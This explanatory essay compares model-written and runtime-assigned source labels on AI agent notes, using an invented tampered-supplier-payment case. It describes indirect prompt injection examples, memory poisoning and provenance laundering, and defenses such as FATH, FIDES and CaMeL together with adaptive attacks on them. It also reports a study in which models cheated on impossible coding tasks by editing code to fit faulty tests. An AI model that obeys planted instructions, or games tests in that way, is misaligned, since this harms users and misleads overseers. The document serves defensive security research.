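# Source labels on agent notes: written by the model or assigned by the system

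## What source labels are and who writes them

A source label is a record, attached to a piece of text, of where the text came from or how far a reader should trust it. Footnotes and the sender line of an email are examples. Source labels matter in software that runs on large language models because such software now keeps notes. For example, a program might summarize a web page, then act on the summary a week later without reopening the page. The language model can write the label into the note as ordinary words, or the software around the model can record it separately, where the model cannot write. Designers disagree about which to rely on, and for what.

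### How an agent reads, acts and takes notes

A language model takes in text and produces more text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. An agent runs a model in a loop, in which the model gets a task, proposes an action such as fetching a web page or making a payment, receives the result as text, and proposes the next action. Ordinary software called the runtime, not the model, carries out these actions (tool calls). The runtime also feeds the model text and stores whatever it writes down.

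A model gets all its information about the task at hand through the context window, the block of text it reads at one time. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy*, a survey of security in AI-assisted programming by Jha, Anand and colleagues (2026), describes the window as one long sequence of tokens. It contains the user's request, retrieved documents and tool results, and nothing enforces a line between instructions and data. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compares this with databases, which accept queries with reserved slots for outside data and cannot run anything in those slots as a command. A language model has no such slots and only predicts the next token.

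That gap makes indirect prompt injection possible. In this attack, someone with no access to the agent plants instructions in content that the agent will read, and the agent follows them. In the example from David C's post, a recruitment system scores CVs, and an applicant hides a line in their CV telling the system to ignore its earlier instructions and approve the CV for interview. David C doubts that a complete fix is possible and advises developers to use ordinary code to limit what the system can do.

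Agents keep notes because context windows fill up and sessions end. In *Context engineering* (2026), a developer guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, Isabella He works with a research agent that must read eight documents of about 40,000 tokens each. One remedy is compaction, which replaces the conversation so far with a summary. User messages, tool results and earlier summaries all go into the same flattened text. Another is a memory tool, which lets the model write files and open them again in the next session. Consolidation is the general name for rewriting conversations, documents or older notes into shorter stored notes. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agent memory, reports that source information is usually the first thing lost in consolidation, since many sourced episodes become one unsourced summary.

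*Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem worse than losing the source, in which a rewrite keeps a claim but makes its source look more trustworthy than it was. The paper calls this laundering. In its example, a web page advises resuming a workflow numbered PM-A011 when setting up monitors, and the stored note presents this as the user's own way of working. The note contains no hostile wording for a filter to catch. The paper reports laundering with all six of the open models it compared as note-writers.

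### A supplier's new bank account

In an invented case, an assistant handles correspondence and payments for a small firm. On March 2 an employee asks it whether Norbury Paper, a supplier, still delivers on Fridays. The assistant finds the answer on Norbury's website, which also carries a notice that Norbury has changed banks and that customers should pay invoices into an account ending in 4471. The assistant writes a note about the account. On March 9 another employee asks it to pay Norbury's latest invoice, for $8,200, and the runtime adds the note to the model's context.

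Nobody at the firm knows yet whether the notice is honest, because suppliers do change banks and thieves do alter payment details on other people's websites. Jha and colleagues distinguish prompt injection, which corrupts the instructions an agent follows, from memory poisoning, which corrupts the premises it reasons from and needs no instruction. A false account number alone would be memory poisoning. If the page also told AI assistants to record the account as "confirmed by the customer", that would be prompt injection aimed at the label.

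Here is the note with a source annotation, a label that the model writes as part of its own text:

> Norbury Paper has a new bank account, ending 4471. (From a notice on Norbury's website, read March 2. Nobody at the firm has confirmed it.)

And here is a barer note with a system label, which the runtime assigns and stores where the model cannot write:

| Field | Content | Written by |
|---|---|---|
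| Note | Norbury Paper has a new bank account, ending 4471. | model |
| Source | web page, fetched March 2 by the browsing tool | runtime |
| Trust level | external | runtime |
| User confirmation | none | runtime |

Suppose the assistant later tidies its notes and shortens the entry to "Pay Norbury Paper at the account ending 4471, per our records." This is an example of laundering, and it removes the source label if the parenthesis was the only one. If the runtime kept its own record and carried it over to the rewritten note, the wording is misleading but the record still points to a web page.

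Designs for such a record can be much fuller. As an illustration, *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) sketches a memory entry that includes a hash of its text, so that any later edit can be detected. The entry also has an expiry date, a signature from the memory service, and a chain leading back to the tool call, the planning step and the user's request behind it.

### Where a text came from and how far to trust it

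The table above holds two kinds of label. "Web page, fetched March 2" is a provenance label, which records where the text came from. "External" is a trust label, which ranks how much authority the source has. Security literature calls this an integrity label. *SPA* (2026) takes the idea from Biba's model, in which low-integrity data should not influence actions that require higher-integrity inputs.

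Somebody has to decide which sources get which trust level, and designers use different scales. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) treats two levels as the standard case, trusted and untrusted. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses four, from lowest to highest: external content, tool output, the user and trusted constants. Xu and colleagues use six, and distinguish between what the platform has from a user's history and what the user has expressly confirmed. That distinction is useful for payments, because an employee's remark in an old chat that Norbury "moved banks, I think" should count for less than the same employee approving account 4471 on a confirmation screen. Such an approval is an endorsement, a recorded decision that raises the trust label of one specific item.

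In the memory system of *Utility Under Attack* (2026), a memory's trust label depends only on the channel it came through, so an untrusted memory may be accurate and an internal one may be wrong. This makes labeling practical, because software can identify the channel without judging the content. But the label can't be a complete defense, because the Norbury notice is labeled "external" whether Norbury's bookkeeper or a thief wrote it.

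### Who writes the label, and who enforces it

A source label has a writer, which sets the label, and an enforcer, which decides what the label permits. People who argue about source labels often conflate the two. Either the model or the runtime can fill each role, which gives four combinations.

| | The model decides what the label permits | The runtime decides what the label permits |
|---|---|---|
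| **The model writes the label** | source annotations in notes | model-written tags that code checks |
| **The runtime writes the label** | role tags on messages | system labels at a gate |

In Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant, the model both writes the source labels and checks them. When an agent learns something useful about a codebase, it stores a note with a subject, a fact, a reason, and citations to particular lines of code (GitHub, 2026). A sample note records that a version number must match in three files and cites a line in each. Before using the note, a later agent is prompted to open the cited lines, check whether they support the fact, and store a corrected note if they don't. This check depends on the model's own reading and on a source that can settle the matter. Rereading the code can settle what the code contains, but an assistant that went back to Norbury's website on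 March 9 would find the same notice whether or not it was honest.

Code can partly check the tags a model writes. In the summarizer from *Attributable by Construction* (2026), each sentence carries markers that point to exact passages in the source documents, and the system drops any sentence whose markers fail to parse. The markers that remain always lead to a real passage, but the design does not guarantee that the passage supports the sentence.

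Bobadilla, Cesarano and colleagues (2026), in *EPISTEME*, apply the same arrangement to tags about purpose instead of source. Their runtime refuses to run a shell command unless the coding agent declares one of seven types of action and gives a reason at least 20 characters long. The runtime then compares the files before and after, and records a contradiction in the journal if a command declared read-only changed a file. They tested this with two open models on programming tasks that no honest solution could pass, and the models cheated in 49 runs. The automatic check contradicted the declared type in 3 of those runs, while two people who read the declared reasons found the cheating stated there in 44.

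The low count is due in large part to the design. In 33 of the 49 runs the agent changed its code to fit a faulty test, but it always did so with file-editing tools, for which the runtime assigns the type itself, so there was no declaration to refute. This suggests that code can check a model's source label only against something the runtime has observed. A label reading "from the user" can be checked if the runtime logged what the user typed, but then it may make more sense for the runtime to write the label itself.

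Role tags reverse this division of work. The runtime marks each message as coming from the system (the developer's standing instructions), the user or a tool, and the effect of those marks depends on the model. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests them as an existing basis for labeling parts of the context, but how well models perceive them has to be tested. Role tags have another weakness for notes, which is that they record only how a text reached the model this time. When the runtime pastes the Norbury note into a prompt on March 9, the tag describes that delivery and doesn't identify the web page behind the note.

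In the remaining combination, the runtime does both jobs. A gate is a check in the runtime that allows or refuses a tool call, and it can use system labels to decide. Fan and colleagues built one that checks each argument of a call separately. In their example, a user asks an agent to summarize a web page and email the summary to a boss. The page may determine the body of the email, since that is the task, but not the recipient. Their rules class both recipients and accounts as targets, which need a more trusted source than content does. By that logic, Norbury's notice could supply the memo line of the transfer but not the account number. Xu and colleagues' gate requires explicit user confirmation before any purchase, so it would block the $8,200 transfer until someone at the firm had endorsed the new account.

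Working systems combine these arrangements. Xu and colleagues let the model write readable source cues into its notes, but their gate reads only the fields that the platform maintains, so the words "user-confirmed" in a note authorize nothing. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026) similarly lets models write and transform content but never generate or rewrite an authoritative source identifier. *Utility Under Attack* lets the party writing to memory declare a lower trust level than its own, but never a higher one. That rule suggests a compromise in which a model refines labels within limits that the runtime sets.

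### What a label is for

Much of the disagreement comes from people having different uses in mind. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on recording what agents do, lists six purposes for such records: verification, attribution, debugging, safety enforcement, audit and recovery. For notes, it is enough to distinguish three purposes.

A label can help a reader, human or model, judge a claim by describing what the claim is based on. Plain words work well for this. For example, a careful bookkeeper who read "Nobody at the firm has confirmed it" would call to check. A vague or incomplete label can still be of some use.

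Labels can also let someone audit and correct notes. Say the firm learns in April that a thief had been editing Norbury's website since February. It now needs to find every note that descends from that site, including notes that no longer mention it. *SuperLocalMemory* (2026) keeps four fields with each memory for such audits: the agent that created it, the protocol it came through, that agent's trust score at the time, and a dated list of modifications. An investigator can then isolate everything one agent wrote. In Copilot's memory, according to GitHub's documentation, repository owners can review and delete stored facts, and users can do the same with their own preferences, which may include direct quotations from the user. Auditing requires consistent labels, since an investigator who searches for "Norbury's website" will miss a note that the model labeled "supplier page". It also requires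 records that nobody has altered since, and Wang and colleagues could not establish protection against tampering for any of the systems they reviewed.

The remaining use of a label is to decide whether an action may go ahead. The label must then be reliable even when someone is trying to falsify it, because a wrong label can release a payment. *OpenAgentFlow* (2026), a design for policing fleets of agents, accepts that metadata supplied by an agent may help with debugging, but does not base its deterministic enforcement on a bare claim of provenance. Wang and colleagues likewise rank an agent's own report of its sources as the weakest kind of record, below runtime logs and what a judge works out afterwards, because a citation need not support the claim beside it. They add, however, that while a log can establish that a tool returned a text and that the agent read it, deciding whether the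 text supports a conclusion always takes judgment. So a label that is too weak to authorize a payment may still be the best evidence a reader has.

### Where the positions part

One position lets the model annotate its own notes, a second has the runtime assign the labels, and a third lets the model adjust labels within bounds that the runtime enforces. They differ first on what a good label needs to contain. The runtime can detect that a web page arrived through the browsing tool, but something has to read the page to notice that it concerned an unexplained change of bank details.

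The two kinds of label also differ in how well they survive rewriting and attack. An annotation is part of the text, so any rewrite could lose or alter it, and an attacker whose words reach the model may be able to remove a label or forge one (attach a label that the text shouldn't have). A system label avoids those dangers only if the runtime can work out which inputs a rewritten note came from, which is hard when a model has read twenty documents and written one paragraph. A model may also read "nobody has confirmed this" and make the payment anyway.

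Norbury may really have changed banks. A gate that refuses every account number from a web page will stop the thief, but it will also delay an honest supplier's invoice until a person steps in. How serious a problem this is depends largely on how often it happens and who has the authority to approve the payment.

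## The case for letting the model annotate its own notes

Suppose the assistant had read three texts before writing its note about Norbury Paper: the supplier's website, an email from a Norbury driver and an old invoice. The note gives a delivery day, a bank account and a contact name. The runtime's log shows that three texts went into the context window and one note came out, but not that the delivery day came from the email and the account number from the website. The main argument for source annotations is that the model, which read the texts and wrote the note, can put a source after each sentence. A runtime that records only the inputs will usually give the whole note one label, however mixed its contents are.

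### Labeling each sentence at the time of writing

In their survey of agent records, Wang and colleagues also argue that an agent should record a note's source when it stores the note, because otherwise a later check can examine only the note's wording. They want each note to carry the type of source, the time, the agent that wrote it, the supporting evidence, the kind of rewriting involved, a confidence level and a history of updates. Ordinary software can fill in the time and the agent's name, but the evidence and the confidence level require something that has read the text. Their distinction between extracted and inferred facts requires this too. For example, "Norbury's website announces a new bank account" is an extracted fact, while "Norbury's old account is closed" is an inference.

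Some memory systems require such links. *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* (2026) presents MEMIR, in which a language model turns source text into separate claims, each of which must point to at least one piece of source evidence. The idea comes from source monitoring, a psychological theory about how people distinguish what they observed from what they generated or reconstructed.

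One model can write a note and another can annotate it. In *When Memory Becomes Authority* (2026), a second model receives a finished list of memories and the conversation they came from, with its messages numbered. It isn't allowed to edit the memories. For each one, it names the single message that most directly establishes the whole claim. Its instructions describe the job as "source attribution, not truth verification".

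But the model generates the annotation as text, so it can name a plausible source instead of the real one. *GenerationPrograms* (Wan, Hirsch and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes corroborative attribution, which names a source that supports a statement, from contributive attribution, which names the source the statement came from. Most citation methods provide only the corroborative kind. Either kind works for an employee checking Norbury's account number. But an investigator looking for every note derived from the tampered website needs the contributive kind, and would miss a note that cited a trade directory with the same number.

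### Plain text and a change to the prompt

An annotation goes wherever the text goes. If an employee pastes the Norbury note into an email to the firm's accountant, the words "Nobody at the firm has confirmed it" go with it, and the accountant can read them without special software. A system label stays in the runtime's database unless the receiving program understands the same format. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) makes a similar case for readable notes. It gives a research agent a folder of plain text files as its memory, and predicts that such files will remain valuable even as context windows grow, because people can inspect and edit them.

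The same agent shows how simple an annotation scheme can be. One of its files holds general lessons and starts with instructions to tag entries by type when useful and to note whether the evidence is weak, moderate or strong. The agent is also supposed to imagine its future self reading the file and consider whether each entry would be clear. After every reset, the runtime puts this whole file into the system prompt, so the model sees the grades along with the lessons. A second file records past events, but the prompt includes only a one-line summary of each entry. The model won't see a source recorded further down in an entry unless it opens the file.

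GitHub's Copilot, a commercial product, also has its model store citations with each fact. A firm like Norbury's customer could add one sentence to its assistant's instructions, telling it to record the source and date of every fact and whether anyone has confirmed it. A stricter prompt could require a fixed set of labeled fields.

A model asked to cite its sources doesn't always do so. Wan and colleagues asked GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to answer questions from a set of documents and cite them as it wrote. It left 25.8% of sentences without a citation on one set of questions and 40% on another. Newer models may well do better. Wan and colleagues' own design makes such omissions impossible. The model first writes a short Python program that lists which source sentences to paraphrase, compress or fuse, and the runtime then runs each operation with further model calls. The sentences that go into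 an operation become the citations for its output.

With this design, every sentence had a citation. The citation quality score, which combines how often the cited documents support a sentence with how often each citation is needed or accurate, rose from 62.7 to 87.1 on the first set and from 55.4 to 94.4 on the second. The answers got somewhat worse. On the second set, their overlap with reference answers fell from 39.4 to 32.3, although Wan and colleagues found a smaller drop when people and stronger models did the grading. So the one-sentence prompt is the form of self-annotation that takes the least work, and more reliable forms take more.

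How much an omission matters depends on what the label is protecting against. When all the sources are honest, a missing citation only wastes some of the reader's time. Several memory systems address this problem, including *Agent Zero Memory* (2026), which either returns an answer with citations and a confidence score between 0 and 1 or declines to answer. It keeps raw source text apart from the notes built on it, so a mistaken inference can't overwrite the source. It also describes a rival system, Mastra, as rewriting its log of observations and retaining no provenance afterwards. This is a developer's description of a competitor, but it illustrates how provenance can be lost without an attacker.

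### Claim-anchored summarization

CAMS, the summarizer from *Attributable by Construction*, is the most fully developed example of annotations that code can check. Shuo Guan designed it to summarize several news articles about the same event.

The model first breaks each article into atomic claims, which are statements that contain a single fact and make sense on their own. It returns each claim with a word-for-word supporting quotation and the article's number. Code then finds the quotation in the article, rather than relying on the model for its position, because models miscount positions and invent them. The code tries an exact match, then a near match that ignores differences in capitals, spacing and punctuation, and drops the claim if both fail. In a sample of 1,000 sets of articles, it matched 88% of quotations exactly and another 9% by near match.

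Next, CAMS merges claims from different articles that state the same fact. Software that groups sentences by similarity of meaning will group "30 killed" with "47 killed", so a separate language-inference model must confirm that each claim implies the other. A merged cluster keeps the quotations from all its claims. Claims that contradict each other get a conflict link.

CAMS then chooses what to include. A small scoring model rates each cluster *g* for its importance and for how well its own quotations support it, giving *s*(*g*). The program subtracts a penalty for repeating something already in the set *S* of chosen clusters:

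score(*g*) = *s*(*g*) − 0.5 × (highest similarity between *g* and any cluster in *S*)

It adds the best-scoring cluster, recalculates and stops when no remaining cluster reaches 0.6.

The language model turns the chosen clusters into prose and must end every sentence with identifiers such as [g3, g7]. Code uses a stored table to trace these identifiers back to the quotations. Another inference model then checks whether the cited passages support both the sentence as a whole and each fact in it. Checking each fact catches an unsupported clause in an otherwise sound sentence. CAMS tries up to twice to repair a sentence that fails, and deletes it if it still fails.

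In one of Guan's examples, three articles report a Class I drug recall, the US Food and Drug Administration's most severe category, and a single identifier leads to all three passages. The articles give different causes. The company blamed an outside solvent supplier, while investigators traced the contamination to the company's own plant in Ohio, and CAMS records the two claims as a conflict. When a language model summarized the same articles directly, it gave only the company's explanation. It also told patients to consult their doctors and cited a passage that doesn't contain that advice.

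Code verifies the quotations and identifiers, while models handle the meaning. Guan measured how often the models made mistakes. About 10% of the extracted claims were not supported by their own quotations, and filtering reduced this to 6%. In 12% of the claims, the model filled in a wrong name, time or place when it rewrote the claim to stand alone.

To test attribution to several sources at once, Guan took 450 facts that human annotators had traced to two or more articles. The main comparison was with Attribute First, which selects passages before writing but cannot record that two passages state the same fact. Another baseline added a second citation to everything, to show how much a system could gain by citing more. In a separate study, three graduate students judged 255 claims from each of three systems, seeing only the material that the system had cited.

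| System | Share of true sources cited | Share of citations that were correct | Claims judged fully supported | Time to check a claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model citing whole passages | not tested | not tested | 68% | 31 seconds |
| Always cite a second source | 57% | 55% | not tested | not tested |
| Attribute First | 38% | 61% | 82% | 14 seconds |
| CAMS | 64% | 75% | 89% | 9 seconds |

The rise from 38% to 64% depends on merging claims across articles. Without that step, CAMS found only 31% of the true sources. Checking was 3.4 times faster than with whole passages, but Attribute First also achieves most of that gain, because both systems point to short pieces of text.

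Guan also tried adding the citations after the summary was finished, with everything else unchanged. Citation accuracy fell only from 84% to 79%, but 11% of the sentences had no citation. This supports recording sources during writing, mainly because it prevents missing citations.

CAMS costs about eight times as much as asking a model for a summary and takes 65 seconds longer, though a reader makes up that time after checking about three claims. Guan tested it only on English-language news articles, whereas an agent's notes also draw on chats and tool results.

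The quotation check would still be useful for notes. If the agent wrote that an employee had confirmed account 4471, it would have to quote the employee's message, and a code search of that message would not find an invented confirmation. But the agent could instead quote the employee's real question about Friday deliveries. That quotation would pass the search, and only a judgment about meaning would show that it doesn't confirm the account. The runtime would also have to keep a copy of everything the agent read, so this stronger kind of annotation gives up some of the independence from the runtime that made plain text attractive.

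### Secret tags and instruction references

In the strongest security version of self-annotation, the model marks each part of its answer to show whose instruction it was following, and code discards any part without the right mark.

*FATH* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) addresses a weakness in ordinary defenses. A developer can tell the model to ignore instructions in outside text, but an attacker can insert text telling it to ignore the developer, and the model has to choose. FATH has the model respond to every instruction and sort its responses. For each query, code uses a cryptographic hash to generate five new tags that an attacker can't predict. Two enclose the user's instruction and the outside text. The model uses the other three to mark its reasoning, its response to the user and its response to anything else. The prompt explains the scheme and includes worked examples. Code then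 extracts the text inside the tags for the user's response and discards the rest.

Wang and colleagues tested FATH on GPT-3.5 and the smallest Llama 3 model, both now several generations old. With FATH, five standard attacks succeeded at most 2% of the time on GPT-3.5 and 10% on Llama 3, compared with 30% to 98% without a defense. They also wrote an adaptive attack, designed with full knowledge of the defense, that imitated the format with made-up tags and instructed the model to put the injected answer in the user's section. It never succeeded on GPT-3.5 but succeeded in 26% to 34% of attempts on Llama 3. In a second benchmark, where injected text tried to trigger harmful tool calls such as unauthorized payments, FATH stopped every attack on both models. An automated judge's scores for the usefulness of answers fell by about 1 to 1.6 points out of 10 with FATH.

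A further experiment suggests that the defense depends less on secrecy than on the model following instructions. On GPT-3.5, removing the secret tags let 6% to 18% of adaptive attacks through, while removing the instructions for sorting the answers let through 34% to 56%. Weng, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *From Neural Intent to Cryptographic Authorization*, retested FATH on newer models while developing a rival defense. It did well on a standard benchmark, but attacks tailored to it often got the model to put the attacker's text inside the trusted tags, which removes the need to learn the secret.

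Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness via Referencing*, noticed that a hijacked model sometimes wrote a phrase like "For the second instruction" before obeying that instruction. Their defense makes such labels compulsory. Code divides the input into numbered lines, with the user's instruction always on line 1. The model must begin each response by giving the line number of the instruction it is following and restating the instruction. Code keeps the response to line 1 and deletes the others. The prompt needs two worked examples, because without them some models broke the format and the filter deleted correct answers.

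In tests with 900 questions whose source passages contained injected instructions, attacks succeeded at most 4% of the time on three small open models, compared with 54% to 97% with no defense. On GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, they succeeded less than 2% of the time. Accuracy on ordinary questions didn't fall. However, Chen and colleagues assumed that attackers would not know how the defense worked. They acknowledge that an attacker who did could tell the model to start its reply with the tag for line 1, and they propose choosing a random tag for each interaction. They tested random tags only against the standard attacks, not against an attacker who tells the model to reuse whatever tag it was given for the user's instruction.

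More recent work casts doubt on defenses that depend on the model's cooperation. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine set-ups meant to keep secrets from leaking, using more than 20,000 attacks from a language model that learned from its failures over hundreds of rounds. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke, and only a filter in application code held. FATH and referencing also filter in code, but their filters look for a mark that the model placed, so they still depend on the model placing it correctly.

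### What the proponents want the labels to do

Most of these labels are meant to help a reader judge a claim. Guan intends CAMS for legal, medical, regulatory and journalistic review, where someone checks statements one by one. Guan also warns that the sources may themselves be unreliable. In MEMIR and *Agent Zero Memory*, the reader is usually a model answering a later question. The stated purpose of the header in *Is this machine playing?* is to guide the agent's future behavior.

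In their survey, Wang and colleagues put more weight on auditing. Wan and colleagues use their programs for correction as well. They find an operation whose output isn't supported by its inputs and redo only that step.

FATH and referencing use labels to decide which responses to allow. They check only whether a response answers the user's instruction, so they miss false facts that have no instruction attached. If an employee asked which account to pay, a reply of "4471" taken from a tampered website would still carry the correct tag.

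## The case for labels assigned by the runtime

Suppose Norbury's website also had a line of white text on a white background telling AI assistants to record the new account as "confirmed by the customer". The assistant has to read the page to write a note about the account, and the same model writes both the note and its source annotation. If the model follows the hidden line, both will be wrong. Security designers therefore distrust self-labeling, which is least reliable during an attack, when the firm most needs accurate labels.

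Microsoft's *Information flow control moving toward secure autonomous agents* gives a broader rule of thumb: anything an agent can do for its user can also happen because of a model's mistake or a prompt injection. This rule also applies to writing source labels.

A check is therefore only as secure as the data it reads. If a payment gate looks for the words "confirmed by the customer" in a note, anyone who can get those words into the note can open the gate. If the gate instead reads a database field that only the runtime's code can set, editing a web page is no longer enough, and the attacker has to break into the firm's computers. Better models make injections less frequent but don't change this. According to Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), current models are good at resisting obvious injections, but an agent only has to be wrong once for an attack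 to succeed.

### Rules from the 1970s

Shared computers raised a similar problem, because each held programs and files of very different reliability. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out design principles for these machines. One is complete mediation, under which the system checks the authority for every access to every object. They noted that this requires a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. A model-written label doesn't meet that requirement, because the same model writes both the request and the label. Another principle is fail-safe defaults, under which the system refuses access unless someone has granted it.

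Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976) arranges security classes in a mathematical lattice, an ordered set in which any two labels combine into one definite label. When a program computes something from two inputs, the system can work out the label of the result without understanding the computation. This suits language models well because nobody can say exactly how a model turned twenty documents into one paragraph, but the runtime can track which documents it put in the context window and combine their labels.

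Kenneth Biba's 1977 integrity model includes a policy under which a program that reads a low-integrity file counts as low-integrity from then on. The agent designs below start from the same rule and apply it to a conversation once it contains a web page.

### From the website to the payment

The simplest trust lattice has two levels. If trusted counts as 1 and untrusted as 0, a step that turns inputs *x*₁, …, *x*ₖ into an output *y* gives the output this label:

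label(*y*) = min(label(*x*₁), …, label(*x*ₖ))

In words, an output is no more trusted than its least trusted input. This rule is called label propagation. When the step is a call to a language model, the inputs are everything in the context window. (Some designs have a model estimate which inputs really influenced the output, which permits milder labels but brings back the model's judgment.)

The table shows how the bank account number moves through the assistant's work. The employees' messages count as trusted and the website as untrusted, and the payment tool requires a trusted account number.

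| Step | Inputs | Label on the result |
|---|---|---|
| March 2: fetch the page | Norbury's website | untrusted |
| Write a note | employee's question (trusted), page (untrusted) | untrusted |
| Store the note | the note (untrusted) | untrusted, in a field that the model can't edit |
| March 5: tidy the notes | the note (untrusted), older notes (trusted) | untrusted |
| March 9: propose a payment | employee's request (trusted), tidied note (untrusted) | untrusted, so the gate refuses the call |

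The hidden line on the website wouldn't change the last column, because the runtime doesn't use the note's wording to compute the label.

The firm can still pay Norbury if an employee calls the phone number on an old invoice, confirms that the change is real, and approves account 4471 on a confirmation screen. The approval covers only the account number, so a new contact name from the same website stays untrusted.

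### A proof by induction, and what it assumes

The same reasoning works for any sequence of steps. A text *descends* from the web page if a chain of steps leads from the page to the text, with each step taking the previous result as one of its inputs. No descendant of the page becomes trusted without an endorsement.

The proof is by induction on the number of steps from the page. At zero steps there is only the page, which the runtime labels 0 when the browsing tool fetches it. Suppose that every descendant *n* steps from the page has the label 0, and take a text that is *n* + 1 steps away. At least one input to its last step has the label 0, so the minimum of the input labels is 0 and the new text also gets 0. The claim therefore holds however often the assistant rewrites the note, whichever model does the rewriting, and whatever the page contains.

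The proof assumes the following:

- The runtime labels the page correctly at the start. If a developer declares a tool trusted and it returns text from the web, the proof fails at zero steps.
- The runtime sees every input to every step. The label disappears if a programming error drops it when a note is saved, or if an employee copies the account number from the website and types it into the chat.
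- Only the runtime can change a stored label, and every payment goes through the gate.
- Endorsements come from people who have the authority to give them and who check first. An employee who clicks "approve" out of habit makes the thief's account trusted.
- "Input" includes anything that influenced a decision, and not only the text that ended up in the result. Suppose the assistant pays a deposit to Norbury's old account only if the website announces a new warehouse. The payment contains no text from the website, but the website determines whether it happens.

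The proof concerns labels and not truth, and the model can still misread a perfectly honest invoice.

### FIDES

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, a paper from a Microsoft team, introduces FIDES (Flow Integrity Deterministic Enforcement System), which builds these rules into the agent's loop. The design assumes that the user, the model and the tool descriptions can be trusted, and that an attacker can alter any data that tools bring in from untrusted sources. Each tool result arrives with either one label for the whole result or a label for each field. For example, mail servers can authenticate a sender's address, so that field may be labeled trusted even when the body of the email isn't.

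FIDES handles secrecy in a similar way. A confidentiality label lists the people who may read a text, and when two texts are combined, the new label lists only the people on both. If Ana, Ben and Cleo can read one document and Ben, Cleo and Dev can read another, only Ben and Cleo may receive a summary of both. Before each tool call, code applies the policies for that tool. A typical policy requires a trusted label for any consequential action, and another allows data to go only to its permitted readers. The formal guarantee for secrets covers data that the agent passes along directly, but someone who can watch which tools the agent calls, and in what order, might still infer something about the secrets it has read.

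If the planner (the model that chooses the next action) read every tool result, its conversation would become untrusted almost at once. To prevent this, the FIDES runtime stores a result in a variable when it is less trusted than the conversation so far, and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the name to another tool without seeing the contents. It can also send the variable to a quarantined model, which has no tools and whose answer goes into a new variable labeled untrusted. This two-model design comes from Simon Willison's 2023 Dual LLM pattern.

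Sometimes the planner needs the text's contents to choose an action. It can open the variable, which makes the conversation untrusted. FIDES also offers a compromise, in which the quarantined model may only answer yes or no or pick from a fixed list. A firm might accept such an answer as a basis for action, since an attacker who controls a yes-or-no answer controls only one bit, which can't hold an instruction. By the proof above, accepting the answer is an endorsement, which the firm has given in advance for one narrow kind of answer.

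The supplier's invoice shows why the details of the policy matter. If the planner is told to pay Norbury, it could have the quarantined model extract the account number from the hidden note and pass the variable to the payment tool. The decision to pay is trusted because the planner never read the website, but the account number isn't. The thief gets the money unless the payment policy also checks the account argument. FIDES can enforce such a policy, although according to the paper, the policies in its tests don't check tool arguments.

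Those tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent handles office work, travel, banking and Slack messages in simulated accounts. It has 97 user tasks and 36 attacker goals. The attacker knew which tools the agent had and planted instructions to call them. With GPT-4o and no label checks, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent and 20 against Tool Filter, a defense in which the model drops unnecessary tools at the start. Another 21 succeeded against FIDES with its checks switched off, because the planner could still open variables and continue. With the checks on, no injections succeeded, even against the ordinary agent that read everything.

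The zero depends partly on what counts as a success. AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted three successful attacks against FIDES, and the team reclassified them by hand. Across the planners they tested, such cases included calls that the gate had blocked, Slack messages that the policy allowed, and attacks that changed the wording of an answer without triggering a forbidden action. An attack that alters a summary could matter a great deal to someone who later reads that summary as a note. The team also labeled a field untrusted whenever some attack in the benchmark used it. The tests therefore show that propagation and the gate work when the starting labels are right, but not how often a firm would get them right.

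### FIDES in Microsoft's Agent Framework

In May 2026 Microsoft added FIDES to Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents, as an experimental feature for Python. Microsoft's documentation uses the example of an agent that sorts bug reports on GitHub. An attacker files a report with a hidden-looking footer containing instructions for the agent to read a file of secrets and post the contents as a public comment.

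The tool that reads the report labels it untrusted and public. If the footer fools the model into opening the secrets file, the framework allows the read, but the file is labeled "private", so the whole conversation then counts as untrusted and private. The comment tool accepts only public material, so it rejects any call to post a comment. If the footer had contained an instruction to overwrite a file, the writing tool would have rejected that call because the report is untrusted. Developers can have the system request human approval instead of blocking such calls, or turn off enforcement and check the log for calls it would have blocked.

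A developer has to label the tools that bring data in. A tool that only transforms text, such as a summarizer, passes on the combined label of its inputs. A tool can also declare a fixed label for its source, which overrides the labels of its inputs. That makes sense for a web fetcher, whose output is untrusted no matter who asked for the page. A fixed label would be dangerous for a tool that reads saved notes. If a developer declared the notes "trusted" because they are stored in the firm's own database, the tool would return the untrusted Norbury note with a trusted label.

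Microsoft's announcement and documentation differ on how the feature treats output from unlabeled tools. In the announcement, Microsoft says the framework treats this output as trusted and asks whether a stricter default would be better. The documentation lists the default as untrusted, which is what Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults requires. Anyone who relies on the feature needs to check which default their version uses.

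### CaMeL and SPA make the plan first

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), also separates planning from reading. As *SPA* describes it, one model turns the user's request into a program before seeing any outside data. A quarantined model then interprets untrusted text but cannot change the program. Each value in the program carries a record of where it came from and who may receive it, and each tool has a policy that checks these records. Such policies can express finer conditions than two trust levels can, but the protection depends on people writing every policy correctly.

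The program can't depend on what the agent finds along the way. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with FIDES, where the planner may choose to open a variable, which restricts its later actions.

SPA, a design from August 2026, applies the same rule to stored results. In its motivating example, which resembles the Norbury case, a user asks an agent on Monday to fetch an invoice from Acme and keep the details. The invoice contains an attacker's account number. On Tuesday the user asks the agent to pay the invoice they discussed the day before.

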